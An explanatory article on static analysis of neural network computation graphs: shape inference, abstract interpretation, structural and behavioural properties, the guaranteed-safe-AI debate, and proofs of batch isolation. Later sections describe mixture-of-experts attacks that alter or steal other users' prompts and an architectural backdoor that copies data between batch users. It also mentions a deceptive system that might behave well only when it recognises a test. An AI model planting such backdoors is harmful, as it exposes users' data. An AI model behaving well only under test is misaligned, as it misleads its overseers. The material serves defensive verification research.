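# Static program analysis of neural network computation graphs for safety

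## Computation graphs and static analysis

Static program analysis of a neural network means proving facts about the model by examining its operations without running it. Compiler writers have used static analysis on ordinary programs since the early 1960s, for example to find out whether a piece of code can ever run or whether a variable always holds the same value. The same methods suit neural networks because a model performs a fixed arrangement of multiplications, additions and other simple operations on arrays of numbers.

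Interest in applying static analysis to AI safety comes from the limits of testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) explain in their lecture notes, *Static Program Analysis*, that tests can reveal errors but generally cannot show that none exist, while a static analysis with the right approximations covers every possible execution. Such an analysis can yield a certificate, meaning a statement proved for every run that the analysis covers, together with its assumptions. The main difficulty is determining which safety properties of neural networks can be certified.

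### A network drawn as a graph

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions; a vector has one dimension and a matrix has two. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for storing models, defines a tensor as a pair (V, S), where V is a list of values and S is the shape, a list of non-negative integers whose product equals the length of V. A 28 by 28 pixel colour image can be a tensor of shape [3, 28, 28], which holds 2,352 numbers.

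An operator takes tensors as input and produces tensors as output. Examples include matrix multiplication, ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and reshape, which rearranges a tensor's dimensions but keeps its numbers. The small network below takes greyscale images of handwritten digits and computes ten scores per image, one for each possible digit. It follows an example that Jhoo, Park and colleagues (2021) use to explain their tool in *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors*.

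```
  images             W1                      W2
[B,1,28,28]       [784,120]               [120,10]
     |                |                       |
     v                v                       v
  Reshape -------> MatMul ----> ReLU -----> MatMul ----> scores
          [B,784]      [B,120]      [B,120]       [B,10]
```

W1 and W2 together hold 95,280 weights, the numbers learned during training. Real layers usually also add a vector of biases after each multiplication. B is the batch size, the number of images that go through the network together.

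This drawing is a computation graph: the operators are its nodes, and its edges carry tensors from one operator to the next. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a formal version in which each node v produces a single real number,

out(v) = f_v(out(v₁), …, out(vₙ)),

where v₁ to vₙ are the nodes with an edge into v, and an input node simply produces the number supplied to it. The edges fix which data a node needs. They leave the order of work open, provided that every node comes after the nodes that feed it. Any order with that property is a topological order.

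An ONNX file stores the list of operator nodes, the names, types and shapes of the model's inputs and outputs, and the weights, which are called "initializers". The nodes must form an acyclic graph and be listed in topological order. Every node output has a unique name, so a name always refers to one value.

JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, keeps much the same information in a form called a jaxpr. A jaxpr is a series of typed equations, each using only inputs and variables defined by earlier equations. For example, the equation `c:f32[8] = sin b` makes c a tensor of eight 32-bit numbers, the sines of the numbers in b. To produce a jaxpr, JAX calls the programmer's Python function on stand-ins for its inputs and records each operation as it happens. According to JAX's *Key concepts*, these stand-ins carry attributes such as a tensor's shape and number type in place of its values.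 Ordinary Python branches and loops run during this tracing but do not appear in the jaxpr, so a Python loop of ten rounds becomes ten copies of its body.

### Catching an error before any run

Shape inference is the simplest useful static analysis of a computation graph. It starts from the shapes of the inputs and weights and works out the shape of every other tensor, one operator at a time. In ONNX, multiplying matrices of shape [M, K] and [K, N] gives an output of shape [M, N], and the inner dimensions, K, must match. ReLU leaves the shape unchanged. Reshape requires the input and output to have the same number of elements.

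In the digit network, Reshape turns [B, 1, 28, 28] into [B, 784], since 1 × 28 × 28 is 784. Multiplying by W1 gives [B, 120], ReLU leaves the shape unchanged, and multiplying by W2 gives [B, 10]. If the programmer had typed 80 instead of 120 when defining the second layer, the second multiplication would have shapes [B, 120] and [80, 10], and the analysis would report an error because 120 and 80 differ. The analysis needs no images or weight values to find this error, and because B stays symbolic, the result holds for every batch size.

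Errors of this sort may appear only after hours of training. In another example from Jhoo and colleagues, a programmer writes a network for batches of exactly 64 images, but the dataset does not divide evenly and the last batch contains 32. The program crashes only on that last batch, so a quick trial on the first few would not reveal the error. Their tool, PyTea, reads Python code written for PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks. It follows each possible path through the code, collects the conditions that the tensor operations place on shapes, and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver for logical constraints. On projects from PyTorch's official repository and faulty code from the question site Stack Overflow, it found the shape errors within a few seconds each.

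ONNX's *Semantics of Shape Annotations* defines the input shapes in a model file as preconditions that the caller must meet. The shapes on all other values are assertions that must hold in every run where those preconditions are met. A letter such as N stands for the same number throughout a run but may stand for a different number in the next.

### Abstract values and transfer rules

Shape inference replaces each tensor with a short description and computes with the descriptions. The same method works with many other kinds of description. An abstract value represents all the values that a tensor, or one element of it, might take. A transfer rule computes the abstract value of an operator's output from those of its inputs. The analysis assigns abstract values to the network's inputs and weights, then visits the operators in topological order, applying a transfer rule at each until it has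 abstract values for the outputs. A single pass is enough because this order places each operator after the ones that feed it.

The analysis gives trustworthy results if each transfer rule is sound. Let γ(a) be the set of all concrete values that the abstract value a represents. A transfer rule F for an operator f is sound if, whenever x is in γ(a), f(x) is in γ(F(a)). When every rule is sound, the abstract value at each step covers every concrete value possible there, including every output the graph can produce. A proof about the whole graph therefore reduces to one small proof per operator. Albarghouthi finds the same style of proof in a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who proved a factorial routine correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas.

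Sign analysis is a simple example of static analysis. Its abstract values are "positive", "negative" and "unknown", and its rules for addition and multiplication fit in a small table.

| First input | Second input | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | unknown | negative |
| negative | negative | negative | positive |
| unknown | any | unknown | unknown |

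ReLU turns "positive" into "positive" and anything else into "unknown", since zero counts as neither positive nor negative.

One of Albarghouthi's first examples is a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1), a multiplication and an addition followed by a ReLU. Suppose we want to prove that its output is positive. If x is positive, then 2x is positive, 2x + 1 is positive, and so is the result of the ReLU. Applying three rules proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If x is negative, then 2x is negative, but the sign of 2x + 1 is unknown, and so is the sign of the output. This unknown result is a justified warning, because the output is zero at x = −3.

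Some warnings are false alarms, meaning that the graph in fact has the property being checked. For example, when x is unknown, the rules give "unknown" for ReLU(x) and again for ReLU(x) + 1, even though the sum is never below 1. A fourth abstract value, "zero or positive", fixes this case because it describes the ReLU's output, and adding 1 then gives "positive". The analysis still gives "unknown" for x + ReLU(−x) + 1, which is also never below 1, because the rule for addition doesn't record that both of its inputs come from the same x. Much of the work on analyzing neural networks consists of finding abstract values, such as intervals and linear bounds, that lose less of this information without requiring too much computation.

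### Soundness and completeness

Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction sound if no conclusion derived from it is wrong about the real program, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the property in question. A sound analysis therefore never certifies a false property, and a complete one certifies every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make an analysis useful, since one that answers "maybe" to every question is sound.

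The meaning of "sound" depends on what a tool is for. According to Møller and Schwartzbach, a verification tool is sound if it misses no errors of the kind it checks for, whereas an automated testing tool is sound if every error it reports is real. The verification sense is the one that matters for certificates.

No automatic tool for ordinary programs can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that every nontrivial question about what a program outputs is undecidable if the programming language is general enough. The theorem does not apply to a loop-free graph with fixed shapes, because such a graph has a finite number of possible inputs, and trying them all would settle any question about its outputs. This is impractical, since 784 pixels stored as 32-bit numbers allow 2^25,088 different images. There are faster exact methods, and Albarghouthi devotes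 a third of the book to "complete verification", which turns a network and a property into a system of constraints and solves it. So when people design an incomplete analysis for model graphs, they usually do it for speed.

Shape checkers differ in their approach. *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking* (2022) found none of the earlier tools satisfactory and introduced GraTen, which needs no annotations from the programmer and detects some mismatches but not necessarily all. PyTea returns "don't know" when its solver takes too long, and its guarantees depend on stated assumptions, such as that operations on text never affect a tensor's shape. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) continues a newer line of work that writes shapes into the programming language's types, so that the compiler rejects programs with inconsistent shapes.

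These techniques often appear under three names. Dataflow analysis pushes facts along the edges of a program's graph until they stop changing. Information-flow tracking attaches labels to values to record whose data may have affected them. Abstract interpretation is the general theory of how to choose descriptions and rules so that the conclusions are sound. Cousot and Cousot (1977) founded that theory in *Abstract interpretation* and offered it as a unified approach to "apparently unrelated program analysis techniques". The first dataflow analyses were justified by comparing their answers with another solution of the same analysis problem, obtained by combining the results along every execution path. The Cousots' framework instead checks an analysis against a formal definition of what the program does.

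### Why model graphs are easier, and where the difficulty returns

Loops cause much of the difficulty in ordinary program analysis. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a short loop that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop ends for every starting number. Most model graphs have no loops. A recurrent network is drawn with an arrow from a node back to itself, but it repeats that node's step once per word of its input, so an analyst can count the repetitions without running the network and copy the step out that many times.

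Branches are rare too, but each one can double the number of paths through the code. One model described in the PyTea paper has 24 blocks, each of which applies or skips a layer at random, so its Python code has about 16 million paths. PyTea can discard most of them when both sides of a branch give the same shape. A traced graph normally contains only one path.

The third advantage is a limited set of operators. Jhoo and colleagues implemented 34 basic tensor expressions and built every other PyTorch function they supported from them. In ONNX, once an operator's publishers declare it stable, later versions may not change its meaning, so a transfer rule for it stays valid. Developers may add their own operators, but each one needs a new rule.

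Some models contain tensors whose shapes depend on the data, which makes them hard to analyze statically. The output length of an operator that lists a tensor's non-zero elements is unknown before run time, and according to the documentation of yobx, a toolkit for model graphs, such dimensions remain undetermined. ONNX's shape inference also stops at a Reshape whose target shape is only known at run time. Other gaps come from the current implementation. For example, joining tensors of shape [5, 2] and [N, 2] yields [M, 2], where M is a new symbol, although N + 5 would be exact. Data-dependent shapes also restrict execution, since according to NVIDIA's *Dynamic Shapes*, a network that needs them cannot become a single CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU work that is replayed as a unit.

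Branches that depend on tensor values are a second obstacle. PyTorch's export function, which turns a model into one graph, does not accept an ordinary Python `if` that tests the sum of a tensor, so the programmer must rewrite the code. JAX offers operators, `cond` for branches and `while` for loops, that keep the choice inside the graph. An analysis can handle `cond` by examining all the branches and choosing an abstract value that covers every result. In one of JAX's examples, the graph adds 3 to a number that is at least zero and subtracts 3 from a negative one. One branch gives a positive result and the other a negative one, so sign analysis must return "unknown", even though the output is always at least 3 away from zero.

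To analyze a `while` loop, a static analyzer passes over the loop's body repeatedly until the abstract values stop changing. If a variable starts at 1 and each iteration adds 3, sign analysis settles immediately on "positive". An analysis that tracks the variable's range gets 1 to 1, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 7, and never settles. The Cousots' remedy, widening, replaces the growing range with a looser description that is certain to be stable, such as "at least 1".

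Some graphs also contain nodes that run only under certain conditions. *Relaxed activation analysis of dataflow networks* (2026) reports that mistakes in these conditions can go unnoticed in TensorFlow, another deep-learning library, and that no general analysis for such mistakes existed.

Language models generate text in a loop that runs outside the graph. One execution of the graph typically takes the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) and computes scores for the next one. A separate program picks a token, appends it and runs the graph again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An ONNX inference model is a stateless function, apart from any random-number generator, so any information kept between executions must pass through its inputs and outputs. Shape annotations also cover only one execution. If T stands for the number of tokens, ONNX lets it take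 a new value in each run, and the file doesn't specify that the next T will be one larger. To certify a whole generated answer, an analyst has to prove that each iteration of the outer program, including the code that picks the tokens, preserves the property.

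## Structural and behavioural properties

Checking the shapes in the digit network did not require the network's weight values, because its scores have shape [B, 10] regardless of those values. However, the proof that max(0, 2x + 1) is positive for positive x depended on the weights. If training had produced −2 instead of 2, the output at x = 1 would be zero and the property would fail.

Let G_w be the function that a graph G computes when its weights have the values w. A property is a structural property of G if it holds for G_w for every w, and a behavioural property if it holds for some values of w and fails for others. If it fails for every w, the graph alone determines that too. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) likewise separate a network's architecture, which consists of its operations, their connections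 and their dimensions, from the numbers supplied by training. Their tool, Scepter, computes bounds on a network's values. It does the work that depends only on the architecture once, then reuses the result for new weights.

A certificate for a structural property remains valid after further training, provided that the graph stays the same. A certificate for a behavioural property covers only one set of weights, so the analyst has to repeat the proof after every update.

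Many graphs also contain constants that training never changes, such as masks and lists of positions. If an operator selects one row of a tensor using a stored constant of 3, its output depends only on row 3, whatever the weights are. The graph's edges show only that the operator reads the whole tensor. Such a property is structural given the constants. To prove it, an analyst must know which stored arrays training can change, but an ONNX file may list masks and weights together as initializers.

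### Hard cases

If training sets w₂ to zero in a node that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output ignores x₂. This property is behavioural, because further training could make w₂ non-zero. Singh and colleagues likewise count a connection as part of the architecture even when its weight is zero. If an engineer deletes the connection, the result is a new graph in which the output's independence from x₂ is structural.

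The expression x − x has two edges from x, yet in exact arithmetic it is zero for every x and every setting of the weights, so its independence from x is structural. An analysis that only follows edges will wrongly report that it depends on x. Such an analysis can prove that an output is independent of an input only when no path connects them. Similarly, wx − wx is always zero because both terms use the same weight, whereas w₁x − w₂x is zero for every x only if the two weights happen to be equal.

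A causal mask is an array of constants that prevents each token in a language model from using information from later tokens. The graph has paths from later tokens to earlier ones, but the mask's values block them, so this property is structural only if the constants are taken as given.

Some language models contain a router, a small learned layer that scores several blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. Which expert handles a given token is a behavioural property, but a limit of two experts per token is structural if it is set by a constant 2 in the operator that selects them. A proof about all possible weights has to cover every possible routing, much as an analysis of JAX's `cond` has to cover every branch.

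If the graph has no operator that reads or writes stored state, the absence of memory between requests is a structural property. Training then cannot make the graph carry one user's text over to the next user. The program that serves the model might still save text and feed it back in, so a claim about the whole service requires analysing that program too.

Local robustness means that every input within a stated distance of a given input gets the same classification. It is a behavioural property because it depends on the network's weights. If all the weights in the digit network were zero, every image would receive ten scores of zero. Provided that ties always break the same way, every image would then get the same class, so the network would be robust but useless. Other weights could put a boundary between two classes right beside the chosen image, and the network would not be robust there.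 Robustness can still be defined exactly. If X is the set of nearby inputs and ψ is the set of score vectors that favour the correct digit, the network must map all of X into ψ.

Whether a model refuses harmful requests also depends on its weights, but nobody has a formula for which requests are harmful or which answers count as refusals. Deception is even harder to define, because whether a sentence deceives a user depends on the facts, on what the user already believes and perhaps on what the model in some sense takes to be true. Even a complete description of the network would leave this question open, since the weights determine the model's words but not what is true.

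### Properties of one run and of several

Some properties are impossible to check by looking at runs one at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) represent a run by its trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces belong to the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because a single run is enough to violate it.

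Non-interference, the property that changing one party's input cannot change what another party observes, does not fit this definition. Suppose that A supplies input a, B supplies input b, and B sees out_B(a, b). Non-interference requires

out_B(a, b) = out_B(a′, b) for all a, a′ and b.

Two runs together violate this equation if they have the same b but different outputs for B, and no single run can violate it alone. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's runs together. Their other example is a limit on mean response time across all runs, which allows one slow response if the others are fast enough.

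An analyst can reduce non-interference to a property of single runs by making two copies of the graph. Both copies receive the same b, but each receives its own a, and the analyst must prove that B's outputs agree across the copies in every run of the doubled graph. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation, and they show that ordinary invariant proofs work for this class. They had no complete method for hyperproperties in general.

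A system can also stop satisfying a hyperproperty when an engineer makes the system more specific. In an example from the same paper, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its set of possible outputs reveals nothing about the secret. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit makes only permitted choices, but it reveals the secret. Non-interference as written above avoids this problem because removing runs cannot create a pair that disagree.

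Local robustness needs only one run at a time, because the analyst can compute the central image's class beforehand and compare every nearby image with it. If the requirement covers any two similar images, with no fixed centre, it becomes a property of pairs. The number of runs is thus a separate matter from the role of the weights:

| | One run | Pair of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The scores have shape [B, 10] | One user's input cannot change another user's output |
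| Behavioural | Every score lies between −5 and 5 | Any two images that differ by less than a set amount get the same class |

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem proves undecidability only for semantic properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how it is written.

The proof shows that an algorithm that could decide such a property for every program could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes". For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P halts, so running the checker on it would determine whether P halts.

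The theorem does not rule out a sound tool that sometimes returns "don't know", or proofs about particular programs. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of formal proofs for AI safety, argues in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that proofs are possible. The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a graph has a path from one node to another. A short search can answer that question, and if there is no path, a semantic fact follows: the second node does not depend on the first.

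The theorem does not apply to loop-free graphs of fixed shape, which could in principle be checked by trying every input, but there are far too many inputs to try. Testing a structural property by brute force would also mean trying every setting of the weights, and the digit network's 95,280 weights have 2^3,048,960 settings at 32 bits each. Exact methods reduce the work by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Within each case, the network is linear. The digit network has 120 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^120 cases, about 10^36, although a good solver can rule out most of them in bulk.

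A language model that generates text up to a length limit is a finite system. If developers remove the limit and let the model read and write unlimited external storage, the combined system can run arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem applies to it.

### The argument for guaranteed safety

Most of what people want from a safe AI system is behavioural. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that formal guarantees can nevertheless cover it. The position paper has seventeen authors, among them Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its argument has roughly five premises:

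1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and should meet standards at least as strict.
2. Above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence.
3. Tests alone cannot supply such evidence.
4. A quantitative guarantee can supply it, if it rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.
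5. Engineers can build these components well enough to be useful, while keeping the system competitive with AI that lacks guarantees.

The first two premises carry over standards from other industries. From these premises, Max Tegmark proposes in *Provably Safe AI* to outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law already outlaws drugs that lack them.

To support the third premise, Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Tests also assume that inputs in use will resemble those in the test, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade,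 which they credit to better theory. The comparison supports quantitative engineering, but bridge builders achieved that rate with models and safety margins, not with formal proofs about what would happen to each bridge.

The fourth premise contains the technical proposal. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, and can't determine whether those outputs cause harm in the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable, perhaps by limiting the probability of a bad one, and may include hyperproperties. The verifier then produces a proof or a bound showing that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

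The safety guarantee therefore depends on how well the model fits the world, and the paper includes a simple calculation of how errors weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and n at a thousand, this lower bound is only about 37%. The bound is much higher for shorter plans, which is one reason the paper suggests deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next.

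The fifth premise is the most doubtful, and the authors accept that all three components are hard to build. They expect AI to do much of the work. A system trained only on mathematics and computer science could search for proofs, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code could confirm them, so nobody would need to trust the system or understand the proofs. Even if proofs became easy to produce, the world model and the specification would still have to be written.

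### Writing harm as a formula

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats people worry about are events in the world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It ruled out certain faults in the code but did not establish whether the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only around 20% of the risk to software.

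Harm is also hard to define. A rule against misinformation cannot simply forbid false content, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. The effect of a chatbot's answer also depends on where the user sends it, so the people who write the specification cannot know whose minds to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree, and warn that a measurable substitute may no longer match real harm once a capable system optimises for it.

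The problem arises even in a world made only of software. A commenter on Dickson's essay grants that a proof might show that a program is secure against attack, but asks how anyone would prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every way ordinary messages could damage any other system.

The proponents' main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is true, it can support a proof, however little else the model predicts. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann proposes instead checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter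 a human cell, and forbidding the virus if so. The rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which would be false alarms in the static analysis sense. For machines that make DNA, Omohundro suggests the simpler approach of listing approved sequences and proving that the machine can produce nothing else.

Ammann also argues that a specification need not capture harm in general and can instead name the conditions that a particular power grid or supply chain must avoid. In one design, the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, and hands control to that controller before this stops being true. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification may allow for some probability of harm.

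These replies work where engineers can list the dangerous states in advance. Ammann says the approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. He also largely agrees with the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. The guarantees instead concern the world model, and a checker stands between the AI and its surroundings. Even the proponents' plan therefore provides no certificate for refusal or deception as properties of a large network's weights.

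### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the position paper but was not persuaded. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he had described the biological proposals as wildly beyond the state of the art. Replying to Ammann in 2025, he complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the agenda is feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would serve as tests.

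Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, then directed. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems to carry out its workflow. Dalrymple had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme would instead widen its set of tools for writing and checking proofs, possibly demonstrating them first with a formally verified firewall.

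By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director, and the aims had changed further. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely than before and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million once set aside for training AI models now goes to the tools. Software with formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, set a precedent for the new emphasis by withstanding sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter. The change partly answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because specifications are easier to write for cybersecurity, though he had already remarked that better software security is not really an AI safety agenda.

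Ammann expects AI to produce so many proofs that trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still read and judge. A specification of non-interference fits on one line and does not refer to harm or the outside world, so a person can audit it far more easily than a definition of deception. For some graphs, non-interference can be proved without the weights.

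## Proving that users in one batch cannot affect each other

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced non-interference for computer systems that several people share. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed it, the theory became a formal basis for military policies on handling files at several levels of secrecy.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, give a version that also covers sequences of inputs. It divides a system's inputs and outputs into high ones, which are secret, and low ones, which are public. Let q(i) be the outputs that the system q produces from a sequence of inputs i, and let i↓L be what remains of i after deleting every high entry. Non-interference requires, for all i₁ and i₂,

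if i₁↓L = i₂↓L, then q(i₁)↓L = q(i₂)↓L.

Two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must therefore look the same to someone who sees only the public outputs.

When a model processes requests from several users together, each user takes the low role in turn and all the others take the high role. For users A and B, this gives the equation from the previous section, out_B(a, b) = out_B(a′, b), and a second equation, out_A(a, b) = out_A(a, b′). A cannot tamper with B's answer if the first equation holds for all inputs, and cannot learn anything about B's request from A's own answer if the second does.

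### Why strangers share a batch

A GPU that handles one short request at a time leaves much of its hardware idle. Serving programs therefore use batched inference, in which they stack requests from several users into one tensor, run the graph once and return each user's slice of the output. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) compares this with early time-sharing computers, where strangers also shared a machine and designers had to isolate them from each other.

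In most networks, stacking inputs in a batch does no harm. The digit network's matrix multiplications compute each row of scores from one image, so the other images in the batch don't affect that row. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) states this as a general rule for models without expert layers.

Models with expert layers can break the rule. If many tokens prefer the same expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck, so many implementations limit how many tokens it accepts. Hayes and colleagues give the usual limit as

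capacity = round(kCBT / n),

where n is the number of experts, k the number of experts per token, B the number of requests, T the number of tokens in each, and C a slack factor that the engineer chooses. Once an expert is full, later tokens skip it. A user whose tokens fill an expert can thereby change another user's output.

To demonstrate this, Hayes and colleagues limited how many tokens each expert could accept in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and no such limit by default. They used a batch of eight 12-token prompts and let each expert accept at most 38 of the 96 tokens. They then searched randomly for seven prompts that would affect the model's output for the eighth, which asked for the sum of 1 and 1. By the sixtieth round, the seven prompts had filled one expert and displaced a token from the eighth prompt, and the model's most likely answer changed from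 2 to 1. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens.

Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's text by exploiting expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. When an attacker's guess matches the victim's token, the two tie for a place, and the order of the batch decides which one gets it. The attacker can detect the tie by changing the order and comparing the outputs. In tests on the first two blocks of a Mixtral model that they had altered to use this routing, they recovered 996 out of 1,000 common English words, character by character. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and a victim whose request kept returning to the same batch as the attacker's, and few real services would meet all three conditions.

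### The threat model

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, turned this accidental leakage into a deliberate attack. They planted a backdoor in the graph itself, hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a chosen trigger. When the attacker sends the trigger, the graph copies data between the attacker's place in the batch and the victim's. Earlier backdoors in model graphs mainly altered the answer to the attacker's own input. Two versions of this backdoor together add 19 operators to a language model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because no standard test set contains the trigger.

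As a defence, the same team built the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses an ONNX file before anyone deploys it. The adversary may change the graph in any way. This could be an insider, or a stranger who converts a popular model to ONNX and uploads the result to a public site. The proof relies on five assumptions about everything outside the graph:

- The server assembles batches correctly and returns each result to the right user.
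- The compiler translates the graph into machine instructions without changing what it computes.
- A user's position in the batch is random or has nothing to do with anyone's input. Otherwise the position itself could reveal something.
- The surrounding program never mixes up two users' KV caches, the stored data about earlier tokens that it passes into and out of a language model's graph.
- Tensor shapes are not secret. A service that wants to hide the length of a prompt can pad it.

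### One label per user

All the users' data enters through the same tensor, so searching the graph for a path cannot prove independence here as it can in simpler cases. In the digit network, a path leads from "images" to "scores", but the edges do not record which image affects which scores.

The checker therefore labels individual elements. For every tensor in the graph, it creates a shadow tensor of the same shape that holds labels instead of numbers. In a batch of two images, every pixel of the first image gets label 1 and every pixel of the second gets label 2. The weights get a neutral label because they don't come from any user. The checker then visits the operators in order and computes each output's labels from the labels of its inputs. At the end, the only user label allowed in the first row of scores is 1, and the only one allowed in the second row is 2.

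The team built the checker on a library that executes ONNX graphs in JAX and replaced each operator with a version that computes on labels. One pass through the graph covers every possible set of user inputs of the chosen shapes.

The proof uses the invariant that changing a user's input cannot change any element that lacks that user's label. The initial labels satisfy this invariant, and a sound transfer rule preserves it from an operator's inputs to its outputs. Unlike signs, labels describe how a value may vary between runs, so the analyst needs only one copy of the graph.

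A full record of influences would be large. With 256 users in a batch, each element would need 256 bits to mark who may have affected it. The checker stores only a triple, (F, m, M), which contains a set of flags, the smallest label and the largest label. It combines two triples as follows:

(F₁, m₁, M₁) ⋆ (F₂, m₂, M₂) = (F₁ ∪ F₂, min(m₁, m₂), max(M₁, M₂)).

The neutral label is (∅, +∞, −∞), and combining it with any triple leaves that triple unchanged. A value that depends only on user 3 has the triple (∅, 3, 3). If an operator adds a value from user 7, the sum has the triple (∅, 3, 7).

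The minimum and maximum are enough because a non-empty set of labels has exactly one member when its smallest and largest members are equal. The triple (∅, 3, 7) could describe users 3 and 7 alone or all five users from 3 to 7. The checker can't distinguish these cases, but both break isolation. Combining more labels can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so once the two differ, an attacker cannot make them equal again by combining the mixed value with others later in the graph.

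The operation is also associative, so (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z equals x ⋆ (y ⋆ z), and the checker can merge thousands of labels in any grouping. A set with an associative operation and a neutral element is called a monoid, the term Küchler and colleagues use. In practice, each triple fits into a single integer.

The flags distinguish constants from random numbers. Neither depends on a user, but when an operator uses one as an index to select data, a constant 3 always selects row 3, while a random number might select any row.

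### Transfer rules for labels

Most operators need only a simple rule, and many share the same one.

| Operators | Labels of an output element |
|---|---|
| ReLU, sine | Same as the matching input element |
| Addition, logical "and" | The two matching elements' labels, combined |
| Matrix multiplication, convolution, maximum | The labels of all the elements it reads, combined |
| Reshape, Flatten | Moved along with the element |
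| Gather, Scatter | Depends on how the operator chooses positions |

In the digit network, each result of the first matrix multiplication combines 784 pixels from one image with 784 weights. The pixels all have the same label and the weights are neutral, so the result keeps the image's label. ReLU copies that label, and the second multiplication preserves it in the same way. The graph is therefore safe for batches of two, whatever the weights are. An operator that took the maximum at each pixel position across the batch would give every result the triple (∅, 1, 2).

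Gather copies selected rows of a tensor, and Scatter writes values to selected positions. If the indices are constant, the labels follow the data. If the selection depends on a user's prompt, a sound rule for Gather must combine the labels of every row it might select with the label of the index. The index matters because the choice of row can reveal information even if the rows are public. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. The batch backdoor uses this kind of selection to decide whether to copy the victim's data, so its output gets both users' labels.

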